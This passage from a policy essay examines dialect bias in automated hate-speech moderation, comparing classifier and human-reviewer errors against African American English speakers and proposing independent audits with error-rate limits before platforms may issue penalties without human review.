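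Groups that campaign against hate speech may still want human moderators involved. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that fights online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board that language models could help platforms enforce their rules at scale and free moderators for complex cases. It also warned that words alone don't always reveal hateful meaning. One Instagram video celebrated the murder of six million Jews, using a juice box emoji as code for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A system that judges posts by familiar offensive words would probably miss this, and could flag a friendly greeting. Both errors come from missing context, so better knowledge of each community could reduce both wrongful removals and missed abuse.

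### Are human reviewers any better?

Replacing a biased classifier with biased reviewers would achieve little. Crowd workers produced most of the skewed labels, often with little knowledge of the dialect. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta collection were in Venezuela, and that its creators didn't consider whether these workers understood English well enough.

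Human review can even widen the relative gap between dialect speakers and other users. The dialect user described earlier has a 4.7% chance of a wrongful ban, compared with 0.8% for a user outside the dialect group. If reviewers check all three strikes but wrongly confirm 80% of the mistakes on posts in the dialect and only half of the others, those chances fall to 2.7% and 0.1%. Both users are safer, but the dialect user is now about 24 times as likely to lose the account, up from six times.

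The example supports human review only if the reviewers know the dialect, so sending posts to people who know it matters as much as how many moderators there are. Meta already routes some Arabic posts by dialect, and it could in principle do the same for African American English.

Moderation can also harm the people who do it. EFF and the Oversight Board both say automation has the benefit of sparing reviewers horrific material. Wisniak doubts that this is why platforms automate, and argues that a company that cared about its moderators would hire more of them, pay them better and involve them in designing the tools. EFF adds that the people who label material to train the models face similar conditions. If the restriction covered only hate speech and harassment, software could still remove videos of killings or child abuse without people having to watch them. Reading insults all day is still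 unpleasant, and may be harder for moderators who belong to the targeted group.

Platforms can also argue that their newest systems make fewer mistakes than people, as Meta says of its own. If that is true for every group, a restriction would harm the people it is meant to protect, because moderators would make more wrong decisions about them than software would. Wisniak accepts that language models may do better than present systems, partly because human moderators decide inconsistently. But an average can't show whether every group benefits, so platforms should measure the errors of moderators and software by dialect and hold both to the same standard. A platform whose software is better would then have good reason to publish the figures.

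Even if a classifier and human moderators have the same error rate, the classifier repeats its mistakes, while different moderators may judge the same greeting differently. ECNL fears an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many platforms adapt the same few language models and inherit their mistakes. If one of those models wrongly flags a dialect, its speakers could lose accounts on several platforms at once. Wisniak recommends that platforms use several models, but this would help only if the models make different mistakes. Törnberg's finding that 18 of 19 models labeled dialect messages toxic more often suggests that many make the same ones.

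### What would "while datasets remain biased" mean?

Platforms should be allowed to let software penalise speakers without human review once they have shown that harmless posts in a dialect are about as likely to stay up as other harmless posts. This is a better condition than the one campaigners sometimes propose, that the restriction last "while datasets remain biased". No dataset is free of bias, so a platform could never meet that condition, and restrictions that nobody can satisfy tend to be ignored. It would also miss some of the systems it should cover. A platform that gives a general-purpose language model its written policy may have no abuse dataset at all, and could claim to be exempt while flagging posts in the dialect just as often.

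Someone then has to measure this, and the platform has a stake in the result. A workable arrangement would have an independent auditor choose the method and draw the sample, speakers of the dialect label the posts, and the platform publish the result. The auditors who already check the largest platforms under EU law could take on the auditor's role. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish figures on account closures that the public can break down by region and language. That would help, but the figures would still group all dialects of English together.

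The sample needn't be very large. Nearly all posts are harmless, so a platform can estimate its false positive rate by labelling only removed posts and counting those left up. The table shows an invented audit in which speakers of the dialect label 1,000 removed posts from each group.

| | Share of posts removed | Share of removals that were wrong | Harmless posts wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
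| Dialect writers | 0.6% | 40% | about 0.24% |
| Other users | 0.5% | 20% | about 0.10% |

With 1,000 labelled posts in each group, the shares of wrong removals have margins of error of about three percentage points, so the 2.4-to-1 ratio between them is much larger than chance would explain. The removal rates alone, 0.6% and 0.5%, are nearly equal and would not have shown this difference.

The audit would still need a way to find posts in the dialect, and dialect estimators favour short posts full of distinctive words. The audit should also test the complete system. Wisniak distinguishes testing a model in isolation from testing it in use, where thresholds, user reports and reviewers all affect the outcome. A model could pass a laboratory test while the platform still removed too many posts in the dialect because users reported them more often.

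A finding of "no significant difference" shouldn't count as a pass by itself. A small audit will almost always produce that finding, even when the gap is large, so a platform could pass by testing too little. The auditor should have to show that the gap is below a stated limit, which gives the platform a reason to pay for a large enough sample.

How large a gap to allow is partly a moral choice, but the type of penalty gives some guidance. Many people might tolerate dialect writers having 25% more posts wrongly removed than other writers. But if dialect writers received 25% more wrongful strikes, a three-strike rule could give them nearly twice as many wrongful bans, so the limit for strikes needs to be tighter.

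The audit also needs a ceiling on error rates, since the rates can be equal across groups and still too high. For example, to keep the risk of a wrongful ban below 1 in 10,000 for a user who writes 200 harmless posts in a year, the platform would have to give wrong strikes to no more than about 0.04% of those posts. If every group's risk were far below 1 in 10,000, a remaining relative gap between groups would matter much less.

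### Can a platform ever meet the condition?

Better classifiers could probably stop mistaking ordinary features of a dialect for abuse. A harmless sentence with habitual "be" doesn't look like abuse to someone who knows the grammar, and speakers could agree on most of the labels. Tests of repaired classifiers have been disappointing, but most used old models and small datasets. In a test by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in either of its two dialects, although those prompts were easy to classify.

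Covering every language and country is a bigger obstacle. Wisniak points out that debiasing requires a clear idea, in each one, of what the biases are and who belongs to the protected groups, and doesn't expect platforms to achieve this. If that is right, no platform can pass a worldwide audit. A platform could still pass audits for one dialect or language at a time and have people decide on removals in the rest. But companies tend to invest first in their richest markets, so speakers of small languages might wait indefinitely for an audit while few moderators can read their posts. For them, the restriction could mean slow enforcement and more abuse, unless regulators also required a minimum number of moderators.

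An audit result would also go out of date, because platforms often replace their models, people invent new slang, and words move from one dialect into general use. EFF's experience with the pandemic measures shows the risk of setting no end date. Permission to use automated penalties could expire after a year, or whenever the platform substantially changed its model or threshold, unless a new audit renewed it. Repeated audits would cost the platform more and give it a continuing reason to keep the labelled samples up to date.

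Better training data won't solve the problem of reclaimed slurs, because a system that reads only the text can't separate friendly from hostile uses of the same words. A platform would need to know reliably who is speaking to whom before it could safely let a classifier decide on these posts without a person.
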